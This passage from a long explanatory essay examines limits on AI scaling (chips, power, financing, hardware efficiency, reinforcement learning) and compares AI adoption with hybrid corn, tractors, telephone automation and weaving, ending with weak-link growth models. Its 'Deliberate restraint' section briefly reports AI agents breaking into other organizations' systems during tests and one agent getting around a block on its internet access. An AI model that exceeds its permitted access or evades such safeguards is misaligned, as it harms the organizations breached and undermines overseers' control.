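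Manufacturers are responding to these prices by expanding, but new computing power takes time to bring into use. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 on more capacity, and that its customers were still asking for more. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds a year to the time between ordering it and using it. With these delays, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive in about 2035, rather than about 2030 as the trend alone suggests. Developers could still increase training compute at the old rate for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the chips they have.

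### Money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 to 740 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Most of this goes on data centres and the chips inside them.

The companies that sell the leading models earn far less than that. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $47 billion in May. Later press reports, based on unnamed sources, put Anthropic's above $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI's near $70 billion in September. Together, these later figures are less than a fifth of the four companies' planned investment. The comparison is a little unfair, because data centres last for years and also serve advertising and other cloud customers (Google's cloud revenue doubled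 in a year). But investors are clearly paying for revenue they expect in the future.

Until recently the big technology companies could pay for their AI buildout out of profits. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports an Epoch AI extrapolation for the big four and Oracle. Their investment was growing by 70 per cent a year and their operating cash flow by 23 per cent, so investment would overtake cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. The forecast was close. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish news report, counts $496.7 billion of investment by the big four in the first nine months of 2026, against $498 billion of operating cash flow. In the same months of 2025 they had $144 billion left over after investment.

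The big four have since begun to borrow. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that they and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It also reports that Bank of America expects investment of up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash coming in. In the third quarter, Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in. Its shares fell 11 per cent after the announcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*.

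Epoch AI nevertheless argues that finance won't be the immediate limit, citing Anthropic as evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue and announced $50 billion of new infrastructure. Lenders have since provided nearly all of that sum. They committed $34.5 billion for chips, and the chip company Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stopped paying. The lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion without this protection. Google gave similar support for the buildings.

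The example shows that investors will lend against future revenue, but mostly when a richer company shares the risk. Google, one of those companies, is now short of spare cash itself. Unlike Epoch AI, The Information argues that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that each gigawatt of capacity costs up to $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand will reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would cost about $7 trillion to meet.

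The limit on money is economic rather than physical, and investors could lower it within a week if their mood changed. Even if they stay keen, the size of the world economy sets a ceiling. Epoch AI puts all AI investment at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. At 70 per cent growth a year, it would pass 10 per cent in four to five years. Moore did a similar calculation for chip sales in 1995 and concluded that their growth had to slow. AI investment could keep growing at this rate for longer if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

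### How long can fivefold growth last?

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. Its 2024 report concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶, so there was room for a 400-fold increase:

years = ln 400 ÷ ln 5 = 3.7

At fivefold growth the trend gets there in early 2029. The same sum for each of the limits in the report gives these dates:

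| Limit | Largest run possible in 2030 (operations) | Years after Grok 4 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, across several US regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2.3 to 5.2 | late 2027 to late 2030 |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 3.3 to 5.7 | late 2028 to early 2031 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3.0 to 8.0 | mid-2028 to mid-2033 |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 5.4 to 7.6 | late 2030 to early 2033 |

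Latency is the delay while data passes through the model and between chips. Each training step has to wait for the one before it, so beyond a certain point adding chips doesn't make a run finish sooner.

The estimates for power differ by a factor of 100, but the dates differ by less than three years, because exponential growth uses up extra supply quickly, as it did with Bartlett's extra bottles. The dates are approximate because the table uses supplies estimated for 2030, and less power will be available in 2028 and more in 2032.

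The answer for money is similar. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, and its spending is quadrupling every year. At that pace, it would reach $1 trillion a year, as much as the whole world now invests in AI, around the end of 2028.

One contribution to the trend, longer training runs, may end even sooner. Epoch AI calculates that training for more than about nine months is a waste, presumably because chips and methods improve so much in the meantime, and that the leading runs will reach that length in about 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. If nothing replaced that third, growth would slow from fivefold a year to about threefold.

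Epoch AI has become more cautious about how long the trend can last. It judged in *AI in 2030* that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could continue to the end of the decade. In a May 2026 article, it argued that fourfold growth at the leading companies can't last beyond the next few years unless AI transforms the economy. It doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, because companies that spend a constant amount each year still accumulate chips, and the chips keep getting better.

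### Will the hardware stop improving?

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers disputes that chips will keep getting better. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do whatever people can.) His premise, highlighted by Appel (2025) in *Quoting Tim Dettmers*, is that people who discuss AI as an abstract idea forget that "computation is physical". A processor has to fetch information from memory, which takes more time and energy the further the information travels. Smaller transistors save much more time and energy on arithmetic than on moving information.

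Dettmers argues that the price-performance of AI chips peaked in about 2018. Since then, in his account, the gains have come from one-time tricks, such as doing arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, then 8-bit, then 4-bit. There isn't much precision left to give up. Steady progress needs exponentially growing resources, and for years better chips kept much of the cost down. Without those improvements, spending has to grow exponentially, and in December 2025 he expected this to leave only a year or two of useful scaling.

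Dan Fu, another computer scientist, replied that developers waste much of the hardware they already have. Both appeared on the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Fu believes better software can get far more out of existing chips, and that today's models don't yet reflect what current hardware can do because developers trained them on older and smaller clusters than the ones now running.

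The evidence supports Fu's point about waste. When Epoch AI compared its model of chip performance with more than a hundred real tests, the chips achieved about 65 per cent of their theoretical speed at arithmetic and 30 per cent at moving data. But eliminating that waste would at most raise 30 per cent to 100, a gain of 3.3 times, which growth of fivefold a year would use up in nine months. Fu's point about newer clusters is stronger, since companies have already paid for them.

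Dettmers may also be right that the easy tricks are running out, but that isn't enough to support his conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips give about 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year. Combined with 70 per cent growth in spending, that makes computing power grow 2.2-fold a year. If chips stopped improving, computing power would still grow 1.7-fold a year for as long as spending kept growing at that rate. That would be considerably slower, but a halt in investment would slow growth even more. His deadline hasn't passed, but there was no sign of a stop by the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, partly because newer systems are better at moving data, which is what Dettmers worries about.

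### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 that he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 because of how companies have been using their compute. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he points out that a model trained to predict text learns something from every token. In reinforcement learning, it may generate tens of thousands of tokens before getting at most one bit of information about whether its answer was right.

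Reinforcement learning still produced large gains in 2025, but *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) by Ord explains why these may not last. Companies started with almost no reinforcement learning, so they could increase it greatly with little extra compute. If it takes 1 per cent of a model's training compute, doing ten times as much raises the total by only 9 per cent. Once it takes half, doing ten times as much raises the total 5.5-fold. Ord reads OpenAI's published charts as showing that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning improves a model as much as a 100-fold increase in thinking time when the model is in use. That leaves longer thinking time as the main way to improve models, and users pay for it with every question.

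Ord makes a good case that one source of easy gains was temporary. His argument is weaker as a forecast of the overall trend, because he had to read the slopes off a few charts for early reasoning models, and because companies have a strong incentive to find more efficient training methods.

### Doing more with the same inputs

Better methods let developers get more out of all the inputs at once. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If it halves every eight months, developers can achieve with the same chips, electricity and money what would have taken 2.8 times as much a year earlier.

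If training compute stopped growing in 2029 but methods kept improving at this rate, the excess loss would halve every 4.4 years, compared with every 1.7 years when compute also grows fivefold. Progress would be much slower than now but still much faster than the scaling laws alone suggest.

But progress in methods may depend on growth in compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of the measured gain from better methods came from a few changes, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. These changes helped large models far more than small ones. Some of the gain credited to better methods therefore came from having more compute, and it would shrink if compute stopped growing. Researchers also need chips to test new ideas, so the supply of chips affects whether AI can speed up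 its own development.

### Deliberate restraint

Companies can also pause AI training before they run out of energy, chips, data or money. In July 2026, during a security test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got around a block on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause on most training and use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training when it was confident in its new safeguards. Anthropic, whose models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests, paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

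None of this had a visible effect on the supply of inputs. The big four invested a record amount in the same quarter. Microsoft did cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to late deliveries from suppliers.

Decisions by governments, investors or companies can also limit AI growth suddenly, and calculations of energy or data can't predict them. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tighter regulation and a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend. But a rival may overtake a company that holds back alone, so a long pause is unlikely without an agreement or a law.

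How much a pause slows AI depends on what it stops. A pause on grid connections for data centres, like the one in Texas, holds back the supply of computing power, whereas a pause in training leaves chip factories running. The world's computing power tripled in 2025. If it tripled again during a year without training, developers could then start with runs three times as large as before, and would have lost only part of the year's growth.

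## How fast did earlier machines spread, and why did their spread slow?

AI developers can build only as much as their chips, electricity and money allow. The use of AI is also limited, because adoption can't exceed 100 per cent. Once 60 per cent of firms use a machine, that share can't double again, however much the machine improves.

The usual model of adoption treats a new technology like an infection. People learn about it from those who already use it, so the share of users, s, grows in proportion to both the users and the remaining non-users:

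ds/dt = bs(1 − s)

This is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to copy, and it slows again towards the end because few non-users are left to persuade. The formula doesn't include the technology's quality, but the speed and final level of adoption depend on conditions that economists have studied in earlier technologies.

### Hybrid corn

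The classic study of how a technology spreads is *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957). Hybrid corn comes from crossing specially bred strains and yields 15 to 20 per cent more than ordinary corn. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrids in different parts of the United States. Each area had its own starting date, speed and ceiling, and Griliches explained the differences largely by profit.

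Griliches counted an area as having started using hybrid corn when hybrids covered 10 per cent of its corn land. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama only after 1948. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) warns against blaming southern farmers for the later start. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each climate, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies had gone first to the areas where they could sell the most.

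The new seed spread faster where farmers stood to gain more from it. A 15 to 20 per cent increase in yield adds 7.5 to 10 bushels on an acre that yields 50, but only 3 to 4 on an acre that yields 20. Large gains are also easier to notice. Almost every farmer first tried the seed on a small part of the land, and in Iowa, where yields were high, these trials quickly persuaded people.

The ceilings on adoption also differed by region. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but adoption had levelled off at 30 to 60 per cent in the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota. Yields there were so low and unreliable that hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land. Griliches expected such ceilings to rise if breeders produced better hybrids or the market for corn improved. The ceilings did rise, and practically all American corn is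 now hybrid.

Griliches later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with the logistic curve, because it makes adoption depend on the passage of time. In his thesis, he had also tried a model in which the rate of adoption depended directly on profitability. A forecaster who extends a curve fitted to past adoption is assuming that the profits that drove adoption will stay much the same.

Hybrid corn spread unusually fast. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, collected estimates of how long various technologies took to go from 10 to 90 per cent of their eventual spread:

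| Technology | Years from 10 to 90 per cent |
|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, depending on the area | 4 to 12 |
| 21 innovations, typical time | 15 |
| Most of a larger group of 265 innovations | 15 to 30 |
| Diesel locomotives | 25 |
| Steam locomotives | 54 |

### Tractors and horses

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors, and to a lesser extent cars and lorries, replaced most of them. The number of tractors grew slowly at first and faster after 1940.

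Economists long thought that farmers had been too slow to buy tractors. Adjusted for inflation, a mid-sized tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, so it seemed that farmers should have bought tractors at the same rate in both periods. One earlier study estimated that in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but hadn't. Researchers blamed the delay on a lack of credit, uncertainty about farm incomes, and farms that were too small.

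Manuelli and Seshadri argue that farmers had two good reasons to wait. First, tractors were improving. An index of their quality, based on the features of nearly every model sold, more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, so a farmer in the 1950s got a far better machine for a similar price. Second, working with horses takes a lot of labour, which was cheap when farm wages halved between 1930 and 1934 and expensive after they doubled in the 1940s.

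To test this, they built a model in which farmers always choose the most profitable mix of horses, tractors and workers, with no delays and no trouble borrowing. Given the actual prices, wages and interest rates, the model reproduced the S-curve closely. When they held wages at their 1910 level, it predicted about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s. It predicted far too few in every decade when they held tractor quality at its 1910 level.

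The match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because some of the model's numbers were chosen to fit the stock of tractors in 1910 and 1960, and farm productivity was adjusted to match actual output each year. The main test is therefore the path between those dates. Still, the result shows that adoption can follow an S-curve without the infection mechanism if a machine gradually becomes worth buying for more people, even when everyone is well informed and buys without delay.

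Better tractors could also do more kinds of work. Gross, in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, found that early tractors spread rapidly in the few jobs they suited, but reached other crops and tasks only after more versatile designs appeared. An observer who looked only at the early jobs would have seen adoption nearing its limit, although most farm work still depended on horses.

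### Telephone operators

The automatic telephone exchange took even longer to spread. Almon Strowger invented one in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in November 1919. Dial service had reached 32 per cent of its network by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. That year, a congressional hearing raised the prospect that telephone service would be completely mechanized "in a few years". The last exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, changed over in 1978.

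AT&T did not lack money, skilled managers or an equipment factory, so *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) looks for other causes of the delay. The technology explains part of the delay in the first thirty years. In tests in the early 1900s, automatic equipment was no better than human operators and saved little money. But connecting calls was also tied to almost everything else the company did. Operators timed calls, wrote the bills, helped confused callers and handled emergencies. Telephones, directories and pricing were all designed for a system in which an operator answered.

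Existing telephone numbers in large cities didn't suit a dial with only numbers on it, because callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits. AT&T put letters on the dial so that people could dial the start of the exchange's name. It also had to replace the equipment in each exchange, which sometimes meant using a new building, and to hire mechanics, win over sceptical local managers and teach the public to dial.

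Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why such links delay automation. Suppose that one central task, such as connecting calls, is part of every other activity. Automating it saves α/2 on each activity. But doing two linked tasks in the same way, both by hand or both by machine, is worth β, and the company loses this benefit if it automates only the central task. The net saving per activity is

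α/2 − β

If β is larger than α/2, automating only the central task raises running costs, so it isn't worth doing even if the machine is free. Automating everything keeps the benefit of using one method and saves the full α, but the company must pay for all the changes at once. Adoption can therefore stay near zero for years while the machine improves, and then rise quickly.

After AT&T solved these problems, the remaining delay came from small towns. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion possible connections. Manual service therefore became much harder to run as a city grew. In the model, the saving from automation grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so a town one-tenth the size saves only about one-hundredth as much. By 1940, 98 per cent of the fifty largest cities in the sample had at least some dial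 service, compared with 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 per cent of those ranked lower.

AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so its experience may not generalize, but the switch to automatic exchanges was about as slow in Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia's switch took from 1912 to 1991.

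For telephone operators, the change was sudden once it reached their town. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent immediately after a city switched to dialling. Ten years later, women who had been operators before the switch were less likely to have a job than similar women elsewhere, and those who worked were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation. Young women who entered the labour market after the switch were as likely to find work as those who had entered before it. They became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Jobs recovered less well in manufacturing cities and where the Depression had weakened demand.

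### Weaving and the demand for cloth

The use of a machine and the demand for its product can level off at different times. During the nineteenth century, power looms automated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers increased (Bessen, 2015). The looms made cloth cheaper, and people bought so much more of it that the mills needed more weavers. Weavers still had to coordinate several looms at once, and this skill became more valuable.

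Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, turns this into a rule. If A is output per worker and D is the amount that people buy at price p, employment is

L = D(p)/A

In a competitive market, a 1 per cent rise in productivity lowers the price by about 1 per cent. If demand then rises by ε per cent, employment changes by ε − 1 per cent, rising when ε is above one and falling when it is below one.

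Bessen estimates that ε, the price elasticity of demand, was 2.13 for cotton cloth in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. A 10 per cent gain in productivity would therefore have raised employment by about 11 per cent in 1810 and cut it by almost 10 per cent in 1995. These are rough estimates from a model that leaves out substitutes for cotton, but they fit the history. Productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century while consumption rose a hundredfold, so the work needed roughly tripled. American mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 in 2011. Imports caused some of this decline, especially after the mid-1990s.

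The limiting factor was satisfied demand. Bessen's *Automation and jobs* explains that in the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothes, so there was plenty of use for cheaper cloth. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full wardrobes, and when prices fell further, they bought only a little more.

The rule works only while machines leave some of the work to people. If they take over all of it, extra demand creates no jobs. Bessen found that this is rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 census, only lift operator had disappeared mainly because of automation by 2010. That record is less reassuring about machines that can do most tasks, and Bessen limits his conclusions about AI to the next ten or twenty years.

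### Is AI spreading faster?

Since September 2023 the US Census Bureau has asked a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they use AI. At first the question covered only the production of goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from just under 4 per cent to about 10 per cent in two years. In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to include any business function, such as marketing or accounts, and the share jumped to about 18 per cent, mostly because of the new wording.

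On the new question, adoption rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. If this rise is part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, adoption will take about twelve years to go from 10 to 90 per cent. That is as slow as hybrid corn in its slowest areas but faster than most of the technologies in the table. The estimate is very uncertain, because an error of one percentage point in each reading could change it to anything from 8 to 23 years.

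A firm counts as a user in these figures whether one employee drafts letters with a chatbot or software runs a whole department. Surveys about agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, come closer to measuring automation. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Many firms may still be testing AI on a small part of their work, as Iowa farmers did when they planted hybrid seed in one corner of a field.

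The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity did. They distinguish inventing better methods from developing useful products and adopting those products, and think rapid progress in methods does little to speed up the later stages. Factories gained little when they merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they reorganized their buildings and work around many small motors, which took about forty years.

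Narayanan and Kapoor also expect safety concerns to slow adoption wherever mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples is a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program turned out to miss about two thirds of cases. They distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. By August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only about 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

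People who expect faster adoption reply that software needs much less new equipment. AT&T had to rewire exchanges and replace telephones, while most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI requires. Firms can also pay for AI by the month or by the task, which removes much of the fixed cost that kept dial service out of small towns. Because they aren't buying a machine, they also have one less reason to wait than farmers, who knew that better models would soon reduce a tractor's resale value. AI is also improving much faster than tractors did.

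A second reply is that agents may help with their own adoption. They could write the software that connects them to a firm's old systems, tidy its records and train its staff. At AT&T, people had to do all the equivalent work and repeat much of it in every city.

Both replies are strongest for tasks that stand alone. Feigenbaum and Gross pointed out in 2023 that AI had spread quickly in fraud detection and product recommendations, which fit into existing systems, and slowly in drug discovery. An agent can rewrite a billing program, but it can't approve its own use in a hospital or decide who pays for its mistakes. Businesses also need computing power to run agents, and it is already scarce. Adoption in self-contained office work could therefore be much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, while they turn out to be right about hospitals. (Whether the slow parts then hold back the whole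 economy is a separate question.)

### Can adoption show that capability has levelled off?

Griliches's corn data come close to a controlled experiment on this question. Hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage wherever breeders had adapted them to the area, yet adoption levelled off near 100 per cent in Iowa and at 30 to 60 per cent on the western edge of the Corn Belt. The ceilings differed because the same percentage gain meant more bushels in Iowa, so the western plateau was a poor measure of how good the seed was.

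A technology can also keep improving after its adoption stops. Iowa's farmers could not plant hybrids on more than all of their corn land, but American corn yields are now about five times what they were in the 1940s, thanks to better hybrids, fertilizer and machinery. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold between 1810 and 2011, and most of that increase came after 1900, as demand for cloth was being met.

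When adoption levels off well below 100 per cent, the remaining non-users don't find the technology, at its present quality, worth the price and trouble. If AI adoption stalled at 40 per cent of firms, poor reliability might be the reason, but so might regulation, low wages or a lack of suitable work. To find out which, researchers would have to ask firms that had given up AI why they did so, or check whether existing users were giving it harder tasks. A technical shortcoming might also be temporary. Early tractors couldn't work among growing crops, but later ones could.

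Rising adoption also doesn't show that capability is still growing. Hybrid corn spread across Iowa mainly because more farmers learned of an advantage it already had. If AI models stopped improving tomorrow, firms could go on adopting them for years, and the Census Bureau's adoption figures might not show the change for a long time.

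## Do the tasks machines cannot do hold back economic growth?

If AI spreads quickly through offices and slowly through hospitals, its effect on the whole economy depends on how well the output of the fast sectors can substitute for the output of the slow ones. A restaurant that runs out of potatoes can serve rice instead, but a car factory that runs out of tyres can't finish a car, however much steel it has.

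The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and a task with low output is a weak link that holds down total output however productive the other tasks become. The economist Michael Kremer described such an economy in 1993 in his "O-ring theory", named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

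In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti use a weak-links model to estimate how much automation has contributed to American economic growth and how much AI might add. They expect growth to speed up, but in their main scenario the growth rate takes 50 years to rise by half a percentage point.

### What unlimited output of one task is worth

Leaving out the weights that make some tasks more important than others, their production function is

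Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the outputs of the separate tasks. The formula is easiest to follow when σ is 0.5, because it then reduces to

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …

Suppose two tasks each produce 2. Then 1/Y is 1/2 + 1/2, so total output is 1. If a machine makes the output of the first task unlimited, 1/Y₁ falls to zero and 1/Y falls to 1/2. Total output doubles to 2 and can't rise further until the second task improves. For any σ below one, total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task. If σ is one or more, unlimited output of a single task makes total output unlimited too.

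Programmers know the σ = 0.5 case as Amdahl's law. If half of a program's running time is spent on steps that must run one after another, adding processor cores can at most double its speed.

The same reasoning gives the gain from perfecting any group of tasks, meaning that machines make their output unlimited. In a competitive market, each task's share of spending equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. If the perfected tasks had a share s, their part of the sum drops to zero and a fraction 1 − s remains. Raising that fraction to the power outside the brackets gives

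new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows how many times larger total output becomes:

| Share of output perfected | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1 per cent if σ is 0.3. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti take workers' share of output as two thirds and suppose that half of it pays for tasks somebody could do remotely at a computer. Making that third of the economy unlimited and free would raise output by about 19 per cent if σ is 0.3 (the paper prints a factor of 1.18) and more than triple it if σ is 0.75. Either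 gain would be a one-time rise in the level of output, so 19 per cent spread over ten years would add a little under 2 percentage points a year to growth during that decade and nothing afterwards.

The formula understates these gains in one respect. It holds the output of the other tasks fixed, which assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work sit idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, those tasks would have twice as many workers. Output would then rise by 48 per cent instead of 19 at σ = 0.3, and by 100 per cent instead of 50 at σ = 0.5. That is too optimistic, since few accountants could do an electrician's job, but the true figure should lie between the two. Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future do let workers move.

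### How low is σ?

Nobody has measured σ for tasks directly. Economists have estimated how easily capital replaces labour, and Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of those estimates that argues for an average of 0.3, along with newer studies that found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat such figures as upper limits on σ because firms hand more tasks over to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

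Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computing has become extremely cheap. The share of American business income that goes to the owners of information technology rose from 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other tasks, we would expect firms to have spent a growing share of their money on it as its price fell. Jones (2025), in the talk *AI and Economic Growth*, describes this as a case of Baumol's cost disease, in which both growth and spending depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

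This is decent evidence that σ is below one, but weak evidence for any particular value. All of it comes from ordinary changes in prices and wages, while the formula extends it to tasks that become free. People may also find ways to do without a task that seems essential, as they did when dialling removed the need to speak to a telephone operator.

Jones and Tonetti also changed σ between versions. Their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), used 0.5, and the March paper used 0.3. Bayesian Investor, a blog, reports 0.2 in a later version. At these values, perfecting a third of the economy adds 50, 19 and 11 per cent to output, respectively. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites a gain of 19 per cent from replacing half of all inputs, rather than a third, which matches the formula at 0.2. Its author is the managing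 editor of the journal that published Jones's essay on the subject.

### Automation since 1950

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a machine or a person can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. At the moment a firm switches, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the person hardly does. That leads to their central equation for total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain:

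TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline covers people's own improvement and everything else that raises productivity. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year and capital received 35 per cent of income on average. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and that the baseline was about −0.1 per cent. By these estimates, nearly all the TFP growth came from improvements in machines.

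The finding that people hardly improved is less odd than it may seem, because TFP figures already allow for better education. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today probably wouldn't be much better than one in 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer.

Their estimates also depend on the share of tasks that machines did at each date, which they put at 33 per cent in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 2 per cent of the tasks that people were still doing.

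The automated share rose by 22 percentage points in the first 25 years, 17 in the next 25 and 9 in the last 23. But in this model growth depends on the *fraction* of the remaining human tasks that machines take over. When people do fewer tasks, there are more workers for each one, which strengthens the weak links. In the simplest version of the model, cutting the human share from 20 to 10 per cent raises labour productivity by as much as cutting it from 80 to 40. The automated share can therefore flatten as it nears 100 per cent while automation's contribution to growth stays the same.

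To see how much automation mattered, Jones and Tonetti imagine that after 1950 machines kept improving but never took over another task. This would have removed 87 per cent of TFP growth up to 2023. Machines would have become so cheap at their old tasks that by 2023 their share of income would have been almost nothing, instead of the actual 42 per cent, and further improvement would have applied to a tiny part of the economy. For single industries they stop the spread of automation in 1987, which removes half of later TFP growth in retail and software and a fifth in computer manufacturing. (The exercise assumes that machines would have improved just as fast with fewer uses. In practice, companies would have had less reason to pay for the research.)

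The weakest part is the measurement of the automated shares, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. They plan to repeat this many times to find the margin of error. When they halved ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate, machines' lead over people fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the baseline rose from −0.1 to 1.1 per cent, which is nearly all of TFP growth.

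The March paper leaves out how halving the rate would change the 87 per cent. With a lead of 0.1 points, the same formula guarantees only that freezing automation would have removed at least about 3 per cent of TFP growth. In the January slides, where σ was 0.5, halving the rate cut the loss from 134 per cent to 45. (A loss above 100 per cent means productivity would have fallen.) These are all lower bounds, so a halved rate would leave it unclear whether automation was important, rather than show that it wasn't.

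### A long delay or an explosion

To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve the machines. Better machines take over more tasks and raise output, which pays for more research. They call this loop a flywheel.

They run it at two speeds. In the slower run, machines keep the 3.6-point lead over people they have had in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060, after forty years of accelerating automation, people are only 13 per cent richer than they would have been with steady growth.

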